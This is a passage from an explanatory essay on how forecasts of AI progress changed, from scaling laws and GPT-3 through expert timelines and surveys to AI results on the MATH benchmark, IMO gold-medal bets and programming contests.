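where C₀ is a constant that depends on such details as how the text is cut into tokens. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, which is a fall of about 11%. The exponents for parameters and text are a little larger, so ten times the parameters cuts the loss by 16% and ten times the text by 20%.

These gains are slow, since halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), each doubling of compute lowers the loss by only a few percent. But the gains were very regular. The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude, and the design of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books or Wikipedia instead of web pages, the loss was higher by a roughly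 constant amount but fell at the same pace. A company could therefore train cheap models, extrapolate the trend and know roughly what loss an expensive model would reach before paying for it.

Kaplan and colleagues also used their formulas to recommend how to use more compute. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model about five times larger and training it on only about twice as much text. OpenAI followed this approach with GPT-3, which was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that the advice was wrong and that model size and text should grow at about the same rate, with around 20 tokens per parameter.

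Kaplan and colleagues knew their scaling laws had to fail somewhere. At about a trillion parameters, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that amount of text, so they can't both be right. Kaplan and colleagues expected a breakdown at or before that point, but thought their estimate of the point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local fits to experiments, with slopes that vary between settings, and includes a floor below which the loss can't fall.

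Forecasters also need to know what a model can do at a lower loss, which the scaling laws don't predict. Kaplan and colleagues compared the loss to the size of an economy, which grows smoothly without showing which inventions cause the growth.

### What GPT-3 could and couldn't do

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3 as a test of whether the trend would continue. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and trained on 300 billion tokens from the web, books and Wikipedia. Its loss was very close to what extending the power law predicted.

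Engineers usually had to fine-tune earlier language models to get good results, training them further on thousands of labelled examples of each task. With GPT-3, a user could put examples in the prompt instead, without changing the model's parameters. For instance, a user could type a few English sentences with their French translations, then another English sentence, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern by translating it. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning and typically gave the model between 10 and 100 examples.

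The results were very uneven.

| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: general-knowledge questions | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| LAMBADA: the last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| HellaSwag: the most sensible ending to a story | 79.3% | 85.6% |
| SuperGLUE: average over eight language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| RACE: reading questions from high-school exams | 46.8% | 90.0% |
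| WiC: whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4% | 76.1% |

The earlier systems had the advantage of fine-tuning, and the one for TriviaQA could also look things up. On WiC, guessing scores 50%. People score 95.6% on HellaSwag, well above both systems.

GPT-3's arithmetic attracted particular interest. It got every two-digit addition right, along with 80% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit ones and a tenth of five-digit ones. The next largest model that Brown and colleagues trained, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only about half the time and could hardly do anything harder. The loss had improved smoothly as the models grew, but the ability to add three-digit numbers had appeared rather abruptly. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, since a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test.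 GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1.

GPT-3 failed at other things that a child can do. It could almost never restore a word spelled backwards, even after seeing 100 examples, partly because it processes text as tokens rather than letters. Brown and colleagues noticed that it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. In longer passages it repeated and contradicted itself. However, readers struggled to tell its short news articles from real ones, and some people began to worry about machine-written persuasion.

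A pocket calculator could still beat GPT-3 at arithmetic, and a much smaller fine-tuned model could beat it on most reading tests. Anyone who revised a forecast because of GPT-3 based the revision on how fast models were improving and on how many tasks a single model had improved at together.

### The scaling hypothesis

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the independent writer Gwern, is the best-known account of what GPT-3 meant. The strong form of the hypothesis holds that once researchers have a network design that can grow, they only need to make it larger and train it on more, and more varied, data. Sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on everything at once. Gwern thought OpenAI's leaders believed this and DeepMind's did not. He thought DeepMind expected to have to invent general AI piece by piece, roughly as one might copy a brain module by module,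 and then scale up each piece.

Gwern explains why predicting the next word would lead to intelligence by tracing how a model's error, measured in bits per character, falls during training. An untrained model's error is 8 bits. It falls to about 5 when the model learns that "e" is common and "z" is rare, and to 3 or 4 when it learns to spell. Once the model has learned which words go together and some grammar, the error is about 2. Somewhere between 1 and 2, the model writes sentences that sound human for a while, though the error for people is about 0.7.

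Gwern argues that the remaining gap, though it looks small, contains most of what we'd call thinking. A model that has to guess whether "Janelle" goes with "he" or "she" adds less than 0.02 bits per character to its average loss, because the question comes up so rarely. Forgetting that a character died ten sentences ago adds far less still. A model can only remove these last errors by keeping track of people, causes and arguments, so if training keeps lowering the loss, the model must eventually learn to track them.

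Gwern had never found this argument convincing on its own. He thought training might need more text than exists, or the model might use up its capacity on trivia and never learn to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind because it suggested that neither had happened yet. He had expected the curve to start bending by about 100 billion parameters, and it hadn't.

Gwern wrote that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 is in bits and the 1.73 is in nats, the unit that the −ln p formula gives. In nats, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the fall was about a quarter. Gwern calculated that another thousandfold increase in compute would bring the loss to 1.24, a further fall of 28%. That is about the same size as the corrected fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which is still a lot if each step brings as many new abilities as the last. Gwern said he didn't know which abilities would come and knew of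 nobody who did. So the scaling hypothesis gave people a reason to expect progress sooner, but they couldn't use it to predict when any particular skill would arrive.

### The sceptics, and what later models showed

Others saw the same results and expected much less. The LessWrong essay *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* granted that the loss would keep falling and that people would build wonderful things with larger models, but it predicted that these models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. They would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but this would matter little, and they would stay weak at reasoning compared with their other skills.

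Brown and colleagues thought that pure next-word prediction would probably run into limits, and suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and images. They noted that the training objective weights every token equally, so a comma counts as much as a word that is crucial to an argument. GPT-3 was also trained on far more text than a person reads in a lifetime, and none of its training involved the physical world. They were unsure whether it learned new tasks from the examples in a prompt or just recognised tasks from its training.

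The WiC test shows how hard such limits are to spot. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings, never got GPT-3 above chance, and suspected that its left-to-right design was at fault. In 2022 Google's PaLM, which had the same left-to-right design but used about eight times as much compute, scored above chance, so GPT-3 had mainly lacked scale.

The essay's central prediction has failed badly. Models descended from GPT-3 have produced original mathematics, such as the proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations that Genewein and colleagues list, which is more than text that merely sounds like reasoning. The strong scaling hypothesis doesn't fully explain this progress, because developers also added human feedback and used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to train models to reason at length before responding. When Gwern reviewed his essay in 2022, he reported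 that the scaling curves still had not bent. By then the large laboratories had also taken up scaling, and many researchers had gone from dismissing it to finding it boringly obvious.

### Could companies already afford much larger models?

If scaling worked, the next question was how much further companies could afford to scale. Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher, argued in July 2020 that the world might be in a hardware overhang. In a hardware overhang, people already have the hardware and money to build a much more powerful AI but don't realise it's possible, so AI ability jumps when someone finally tries.

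Jones argued mostly by comparing budgets. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in compute, and perhaps another $10 million in salaries. A model with 100 times the compute would therefore cost around $500 million at the same prices, and less with better hardware deals. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital equipment, so any of them could easily have paid for such a model. Jones also considered other obstacles, including the supply of text and chips and the difficulty of connecting hundreds of thousands of chips, and thought that few were likely to stop a hundredfold increase. Gwern came to a similar view. He put the cost of models with trillions of parameters at $10 million to $100 million, and noted that GPT-3 had used only about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, which was by then three years old.

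Jones therefore predicted that GPT-3 would prompt companies like Google and Facebook to start projects 100 times larger, on a timescale of months. Nine months later nobody had announced anything close, and he called his own post "shrill". He still believed that the money was available, but persuading the people who controlled it had proved much harder than he expected. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, nearly three years after GPT-3, and outside estimates put its training compute at roughly 70 times GPT-3's.

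Jones correctly judged what companies could afford but expected them to spend the money sooner than they did. Forecasters who gave Go another ten years had instead underestimated spending, because they assumed that small teams would keep working with small budgets.

### Alex Irpan's revision

In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, the robotics researcher Alex Irpan (2020) carefully explained why he had come to expect general AI sooner. He defined general AI as a system that matches or exceeds humans at 95% or more of economically valuable work. He made his forecast in 2015 and revised it in August 2020 and again in 2024.

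| Chance of general AI | Made in 2015 | Made in 2020 | Made in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 25% | not given | not given | 2035 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 | 2070 |

Irpan admitted that he chose the exact years by gut feeling, and asked readers to focus on his reasons instead. One reason was that he had forgotten to account for better tools. He argued that researchers assume getting something working will stay as hard as it is today, even though their software, methods and hardware are all improving. These improvements multiply, so ten separate improvements of 26% make a tenfold gain. He mentioned Coulom's ten-year forecast for Go as a well-known example of an expert being wrong shortly before the event.

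He had also expected a shortage of labelled data. In 2015 most successful systems learned from examples that people had labelled by hand, and one early scaling study implied that an image classifier ten times larger would need about 56 times as many labelled examples. Labelling on that scale would soon have become unaffordable. Unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, was the obvious alternative but had rarely worked well. By 2020 it was working for images, and GPT-3 had learned from web pages that nobody had checked sentence by sentence.

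In 2015 Irpan had guessed that half of AI progress would come from compute and half from better algorithms, but in 2020 he put compute's share at 65%. This brings his dates forward because demand from the whole world drives improvements in chips, while new ideas depend on a fairly small community of researchers. He had already moved his forecast before he saw what people were doing with GPT-3, but seeing it persuaded him to write the post. The demonstrations of GPT-3 writing computer code struck him most.

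Much of the ten-year shift in Irpan's 10% date, from 2045 to 2035, corrected an overconfident forecast. He wrote that research had surprised him more often than it should have, in both directions, so he widened the gap between his 10% and 90% dates from 25 years to 35. Because he kept the 90% date at 2070, the wider gap alone put the 10% date at 2035. His old forecast was also oddly shaped, with a 40% chance in the five years from 2045 to 2050. The five-year shift in his median is a better measure of how much the news changed his view.

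Irpan's 2024 revision has a similar pattern. He raised the chance of general AI by 2035 from 10% to 25% but left the median unchanged. He now thought general AI would arrive fairly soon if scaling continued to work, but could take very long if scaling stopped working and researchers needed new ideas. His greater confidence in scaling therefore raised the probability of early arrival and had little effect on the rest of the forecast. By then, he had also raised his estimate of compute's share of progress to 80%.

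He also reviewed what he had got wrong. In 2020 he had thought it would be extremely hard to make a next-word predictor act on a user's intentions. Fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses turned out to be enough for most purposes, and a model tuned this way could outperform an untuned one over 100 times its size. He had also described a scenario, which he called unlikely, in which a popular AI product earns money that buys more compute, which in turn makes the product better. After ChatGPT, he wrote that everything he had thought unlikely had come true.

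### Ajeya Cotra's estimate

Irpan disliked forecasts that compare computers with the human brain. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy made the most elaborate such forecast in *Draft report on AI timelines*. It was about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Since nobody knew, she used several reference points from biology. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, and the highest was all the computation nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. The estimates in between were for training a network that does about as much computing as a brain, and they used scaling laws like those of Kaplan and colleagues to work out how much data it would need. According to the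 research group Epoch AI, she reserved 10% of the probability for the case in which all these reference points are far too low. She then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow, and calculated the chance that somebody could afford the training run by a given year.

Cotra settled on a chance of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050, though she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". In early 2021 she gave readers a median of 2055. Two years after the draft, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her forecast moved earlier because she had adopted a lower bar for what counts as transformative, she thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough, and progress had been faster than she expected. Because of the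 lower bar, part of the ten-year shift in her median comes from forecasting a slightly different event.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) concludes that Cotra's premises, including her bet on scaling, held up very well, but that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Her assumption about algorithmic progress probably explains a good part of why her date now looks too late. She assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency about every two and a half years, or improve 16-fold in a decade. Genewein and colleagues now estimate a threefold gain every year, or about 59,000-fold in a decade. Cotra knew that image classifiers had been measured doubling in efficiency every 16 months, but she chose a slower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark and can't do so for a transformative system that doesn't exist yet. That argument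 was sensible and may be correct for some abilities, but it made her date later.

### LessWrong and Metaculus

In August 2020, LessWrong hosted a thread where readers posted probability curves for human-level AI. Some had medians around 2030 and others well after 2050. The participants were self-selected and most already took the subject seriously, so their forecasts can't be taken as the views of AI researchers in general.

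Metaculus has had several questions about general AI with different tests, so its figures aren't all comparable. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reported in 2025 that the average forecast on Metaculus had dropped from about 50 years away to about 5 over four years. In early 2021, however, a reader asked Cotra why Metaculus had a median of 2035 for fully general AI when hers was 2055. She thought that a weaker definition on Metaculus was part of the reason. That median was only about 14 years away at the time, so it can't come from the same question as the 50-year figure.

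The platform's main question requires a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, score highly on exam questions in dozens of subjects and solve interview-level programming problems. The median forecast was about 2040 in late 2022 and about 2031 at the end of 2024. A system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do many people's jobs.

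### What these forecasts imply for single fields

Nearly all the forecasts from Irpan, Cotra and Metaculus users were for AI that could do most or all human work, or something close to it. None of the numbers above is a date for superhuman mathematics or programming.

Irpan's 2020 forecast for general AI sets only very wide limits on the chance that AI will match people in a single field. If all paid work consisted of 20 equally large fields, general AI in his sense would have to match people in at least 19. He gave this a 10% chance by 2035. If AI matched people in all the fields at the same time, each field would also have a 10% chance by 2035. But if the fields were independent, each would need a chance of about 82% to give a 10% chance of general AI. He gave general AI a 50% chance by 2045, which puts the chance for a single field between 50% and 92%.

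Someone who fully accepted Irpan's forecast could therefore have thought superhuman programming by 2035 either unlikely or very likely. These figures are also only for AI that matches ordinary workers, which would normally come before AI that beats the best specialists.

The details of GPT-3 were more useful for forecasting single fields than the general forecasts were. They pointed to fields where people work in text and the internet is full of examples, such as translation, essay writing and code, but provided hardly any evidence about surgery or plumbing. Irpan, for example, wrote that if the coding demonstrations became five times better, they could make programmers much more productive. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the median forecast for when AI would write a high-school essay good enough for a high grade was 2026. After GPT-3 that looked too late, and by the end of 2022 ChatGPT was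 writing passable essays.

GPT-3 was much weaker evidence for superhuman skill. Training a model to predict human text rewards it for writing what people would write, including their mistakes. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, had become better than every human by playing against itself, with the rules of Go determining who won. Irpan noted in 2024 that self-play had worked only in game-like settings that had a clear score and could run faster than real time. Someone weighing the evidence in 2020 might reasonably have expected language models to become competent in many fields fairly soon, and to surpass the best people first in fields where a computer can check the answer.

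### How many researchers changed their minds?

Irpan, Cotra and Jones were unusual. Jones wrote in 2021 that he had assumed his reaction to GPT-3 was typical, then found that he knew nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. Surveys of researchers give a better idea of the wider field.

Researchers had brought forward some forecasts for single tasks before GPT-3 existed. In late 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers and found that several near-term milestones now had earlier dates than in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Forecasts for general AI had not moved earlier. The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. Those who had also answered in 2016 moved their median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) later,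 from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

AI Impacts' own median dates for HLMI changed as follows.

| Survey | Median date for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | about 17 |

AI Impacts' original report on the 2022 survey gives a date of 2059, while Grace and colleagues give 2060 for that survey in their paper on the 2023 survey. Both dates are based on the same responses, and the one-year difference could easily come from rounding or from refitting the curves. It explains why some articles describe the change between 2022 and 2023 as 12 years and others as 13.

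Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved only two years earlier, from 2061 to 2059, despite AlphaFold 2, GPT-3 and other developments in that period. AI Impacts wrote that the timeline had become eight years shorter, because HLMI went from 45 years away to 37. But six of those eight years reflect the passage of time, since a forecaster who learns nothing new should keep the same date.

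This fits Gwern's complaint in 2020 that AI researchers had no real model of progress and didn't learn from their failed predictions. The 2022 survey took place in the summer, a few months before ChatGPT was released, and by the autumn of 2023 the median forecast had moved 12 years earlier. The 2023 survey drew on six research venues instead of two, so the samples aren't perfectly comparable, but the median fell again in 2024 with the same six. Most researchers seem to have changed their minds after using ChatGPT, about three years after the scaling results that had persuaded Irpan and Cotra.

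Forecasts for single tasks moved far less. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates for the 32 specific milestones came forward by about one year on average, and some moved later. This is partly because researchers already expected most of the milestones fairly soon, which left less room for change. But the example of the ten fields shows the same pattern, since a stronger correlation brings the last field much closer without changing the average wait for any one field. Researchers would have revised their forecasts in much this way if they had come to see language models as one technology that would reach many fields, rather than as progress in a single field.

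## Contest problems in mathematics and programming

From 2021, forecasters also gave numerical estimates on questions much narrower than general AI. Contest problems suited this because contests have a date, a marking scheme and human scores for comparison. In August 2021 the best language model could solve about 7% of a set of high-school contest problems. Five years later, AI systems had perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the most prestigious mathematics contest for school students. Almost everyone who gave a forecast had expected slower progress.

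### The MATH benchmark

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, helped build MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school competitions. Each problem has a short final answer, such as a number or formula, that a computer can mark. Most people would get fewer than half right. When the group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

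In August 2021 Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI score by 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Their central forecasts were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, far outside their 90% range and close to their forecast for 2025.

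That score came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. Had it published a day later, the record would still have been about 7% and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Their underestimate would still have become clear a year later, because their forecast for June 2023 was only 21%.

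Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters hadn't tried hard enough. Prizes averaged about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But he had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which faced no such limit. The score of 50.3% fell at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. He concluded that the progress really was surprising, and that the typical machine-learning researcher would probably have done even worse.

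Older benchmarks had given forecasters reason to be cautious about low scores on new tests, which may only show that few people have worked on them. On LAMBADA, a last-word prediction test that OpenAI later used for GPT-3, the best score rose from 7% to 49% within a year of the test's release.

Steinhardt registered his own forecast in July 2022 and reviewed it a year later. The best score by June 2023 was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that this score was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so his median was slightly too high. His reasoning was a bit less accurate than his number. He had forgotten that larger models would also train on more text, and he had expected only some of the improvements he listed, but most of them happened. He had also forgotten that a new model might be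 worse than earlier ones in some respect. For example, OpenAI's extra training used only 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics, while Minerva's had used 26 billion.

The result also depended on the rules, which banned calculators. Within weeks GPT-4 reached 84.3% by writing and running code, but that score would not have counted. By early 2025 the best models scored over 97% on a 500-problem sample of MATH without running code.

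### Betting on a gold medal

The IMO is much harder than MATH, and contestants must write full proofs. They get six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours. About 8% of contestants win gold.

In November 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a near-term event on which they disagreed, and settled on whether an AI would earn a gold-medal score at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included a similar question in 2022. Its 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity and answered other questions that would resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first of their forecasts to resolve.

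| Forecaster | Made in | Chance given to IMO gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% |
| Christiano | 2021 | 8% |
| Experts in the tournament | 2022 | 8.6% |
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | at least 16% |

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) mainly doubted that machines could solve the hardest problems, which he gave only a 4% chance. He thought a gold medal was more likely because four or five solved problems are sometimes enough to win one, and machines would have four years to get an easy set. He also thought the bet provided little evidence about trend extrapolation, since there was almost no trend.

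Christiano said in advance how he would respond if he lost. He would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, meaning a factor of two. Yudkowsky gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so if it happened, an observer who had trusted them equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If it didn't happen, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Someone who consistently gives low probabilities to fast progress can therefore win many such bets and lose all the credit from them in a single loss. Christiano added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so even a full bit might be too much.

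On four AI questions in the tournament (IMO gold, MATH and two reading and knowledge tests), superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. On MATH alone, the figures were 9.3% and 21.4%. Both groups were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen and about direct air capture of carbon dioxide, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their low probabilities on AI.

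### From silver to a perfect score

In July 2024 two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 of 42 points, one short of the gold threshold, which 58 of the 609 human contestants reached. However, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) makes clear that the systems worked under much easier conditions than the students. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them.

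AlphaProof also solved problem 6, which only five students got right, the fewest for any problem. Even without the time limit, this would not have counted as solving the "hardest problem" in Christiano's 4% forecast. He had worried that some kinds of problem are hard for people but easy for machines, so his rule replaced problem 6 with problem 3 whenever problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). That was the case in 2024, and the systems failed on both combinatorics problems.

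A year later, general models passed the gold threshold, and Christiano conceded the bet. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, Google's model for long reasoning, solved five problems and scored 35. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language from the official questions, within the students' time limit, and that IMO coordinators marked them. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model had no tools or internet access and that the company had not relied on narrow methods for this one task. Google had tailored its model somewhat more, giving it a collection of good solutions and some general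 hints about IMO problems.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the 2025 contest was a poor test of how much AI had improved since the silver medal. It uses difficulty ratings from Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The models solved five problems, rated from 5 to 25, but not the sixth, rated 50. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. A model that Google had already released could solve the 25-rated problem given several tries. Epoch AI thinks the new models were mainly more reliable, since they had only one submission and made no logical slips.

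So gold came much as Christiano had imagined, in a year with an easy set of problems. The easy set probably brought the result forward, but it can't have been by much, because AI systems solved every problem a year later. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores of 42, which seven of the 666 human contestants also reached. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems after the students had finished, had a fixed time to answer, and sent their solutions to the organisers for marking. Deedy Das, an American investor, tried the same problems on four other models and said they all scored 42 too.

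A perfect IMO score only ties with the best students, so the contest can't show whether AI is superhuman at such problems. Contestants are also under 20 and haven't started university. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Willison quoted just after the 2025 results, said that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He expected long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data to be obstacles, though he allowed that AI might soon overcome some or all of them. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, as Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

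### Learning from answers that a computer can check

The early gains on MATH came mostly from larger models and more mathematical text. Minerva also wrote out its working before answering. Google had it attempt each problem many times and submit the most common answer, which raised its score from about 34% to 50%. This helps because wrong attempts tend to scatter over many different answers, so the right answer can be the most common even if most attempts are wrong.

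From 2024, companies relied much more on reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The model writes many solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one or runs the code against a set of tests. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, and a right solution earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. A common version of the method weights each solution by how far its reward is from the average, so training makes each right solution more likely with a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one less likely with a weight of 0.25. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Engineers therefore need plenty of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

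A model can learn to reason without being shown how. If solutions that try a second approach or check a step succeed more often, training makes those habits more common, and the model's written reasoning gets longer. Users can then get better answers by paying for more reasoning on each question. At the 2025 IMO, Gemini Deep Think also explored several approaches in parallel before combining them.

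This method resembles AlphaGo Zero's training, but uses an answer key instead of the rules of Go to judge the result. The method's weakness is that a right answer may rest on bad reasoning. This matters at the IMO, where graders award points for the proof, and no simple program can grade a proof written in English.

AlphaProof avoided the weakness by working in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof is a series of small commands called tactics, each of which changes the list of goals still to prove. Lean accepts the proof only if every step is valid. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a one-player game. The position is the list of remaining goals, a move is a tactic, and each move subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score better. When a proof splits into separate goals, only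 the longest branch counts. If one goal needs three more moves and another needs eight, the position scores −8 rather than −11.

Like AlphaGo, AlphaProof uses a neural network to guide a tree search. AlphaGo Zero could start every game from the same empty board, but a system that learns to prove things needs many different statements to practise on, and people had written far too few in Lean. DeepMind therefore had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several ways, which produced about 80 million formal problems. Many translations were wrong, but this hardly mattered, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean can check either result.

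AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 chip-days, or 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. When Hubert and colleagues increased the search on each problem 360-fold, from 2 minutes to 12 hours of one chip's time, the share of past IMO problems it solved rose by over 10 percentage points. For the remaining problems, AlphaProof generated simpler or more general variants and trained on those until it could solve the original. This added another 15 points but used up to hundreds of chip-days per problem, which is why the 2024 solutions took days.

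### Programming contests

Programs are even easier to check than mathematical answers, because a computer can run them. The main contest for university students is the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which teams of three have five hours to solve about a dozen problems. At the 2025 finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that the system had the same five hours and submitted its programs to an official judge.

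OpenAI used a group of general models, none of them trained for the ICPC. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company said that GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems and an experimental model solved the last one. The system solved 11 problems on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. Google's Gemini solved 10. Google DeepMind (2025) also tested a similar model on the 2023 and 2024 finals and judged it about as good as the world's top 20 competitive programmers.

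The ICPC result is closer to superhuman performance than the IMO scores because the system beat every team in the contest. It won by only one problem, though, and its opponents were students.

In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, joined the LEAP forecasting panel and predicted that the best AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming contest problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd also underestimated AI's progress on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

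### Straight lines through percentages

Todd gives two main reasons for his early misses. Progress had sped up in 2024 and he wasn't sure it would stay fast, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise in score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in raw percentages would expect the same progress to raise a score of 10% only to 12%.

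A hypothetical benchmark shows how large this error can get. Suppose the score starts at 2% and the odds of solving a problem (right answers divided by wrong ones) triple every year. The trend is then a straight line on a logistic scale, which plots the logarithm of the odds. Two forecasters see the starting score and the score for year 1. One extrapolates by adding the same number of points each year, and the other by multiplying the score by the same factor, which gives a straight line on a log scale.

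| Year | Actual score | Adding points | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 9.5% | 16.6% |
| 3 | 35.5% | 13.3% | 48.0% |
| 4 | 62.3% | 17.1% | over 100% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 20.8% | impossible |

By year 4 the forecaster who adds points is 45 points too low, although the trend hasn't changed. Multiplying works well while scores are small but later predicts impossible scores. The logistic curve often fits better because a benchmark usually has a few easy problems, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. A steadily improving model's score therefore rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Adding points can also produce forecasts that are too high. A forecaster who saw only years 3 and 4 would add 27 points a year and expect over 100% by year 6, when the true figure is about 94%.

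Forecasters are usually advised to extend the trend. Across the 38 questions that had resolved in the 2022 tournament, most of which weren't about AI, the Forecasting Research Institute found that even the participants' combined forecasts did no better than simple trend extrapolation. But for a benchmark score, a forecaster has to choose a scale before extending the trend, and in the example that choice makes a difference of 45 points.

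The choice of scale doesn't explain every miss. The Hypermind forecast for MATH rose from 6.9% to 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%, roughly doubling the odds of a correct answer each year, so the forecasters already expected something close to a logistic curve. The odds actually rose 14-fold in the first year. In the second year they rose 2.3-fold, which is near the forecast rate. The forecasters' main error was not foreseeing Minerva, and no choice of scale would have helped, because in August 2021 MATH was only a few months old and had almost no past scores to plot.

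## Unsolved problems in mathematics

Between July and early December 2026, AI solved or helped to solve seven famous open problems in mathematics. Forecasters who had watched AI do well in contests had expected such problems to take much longer, typically until the 2030s or later, because nobody knows the answer to an open problem or whether current methods are enough to find it.

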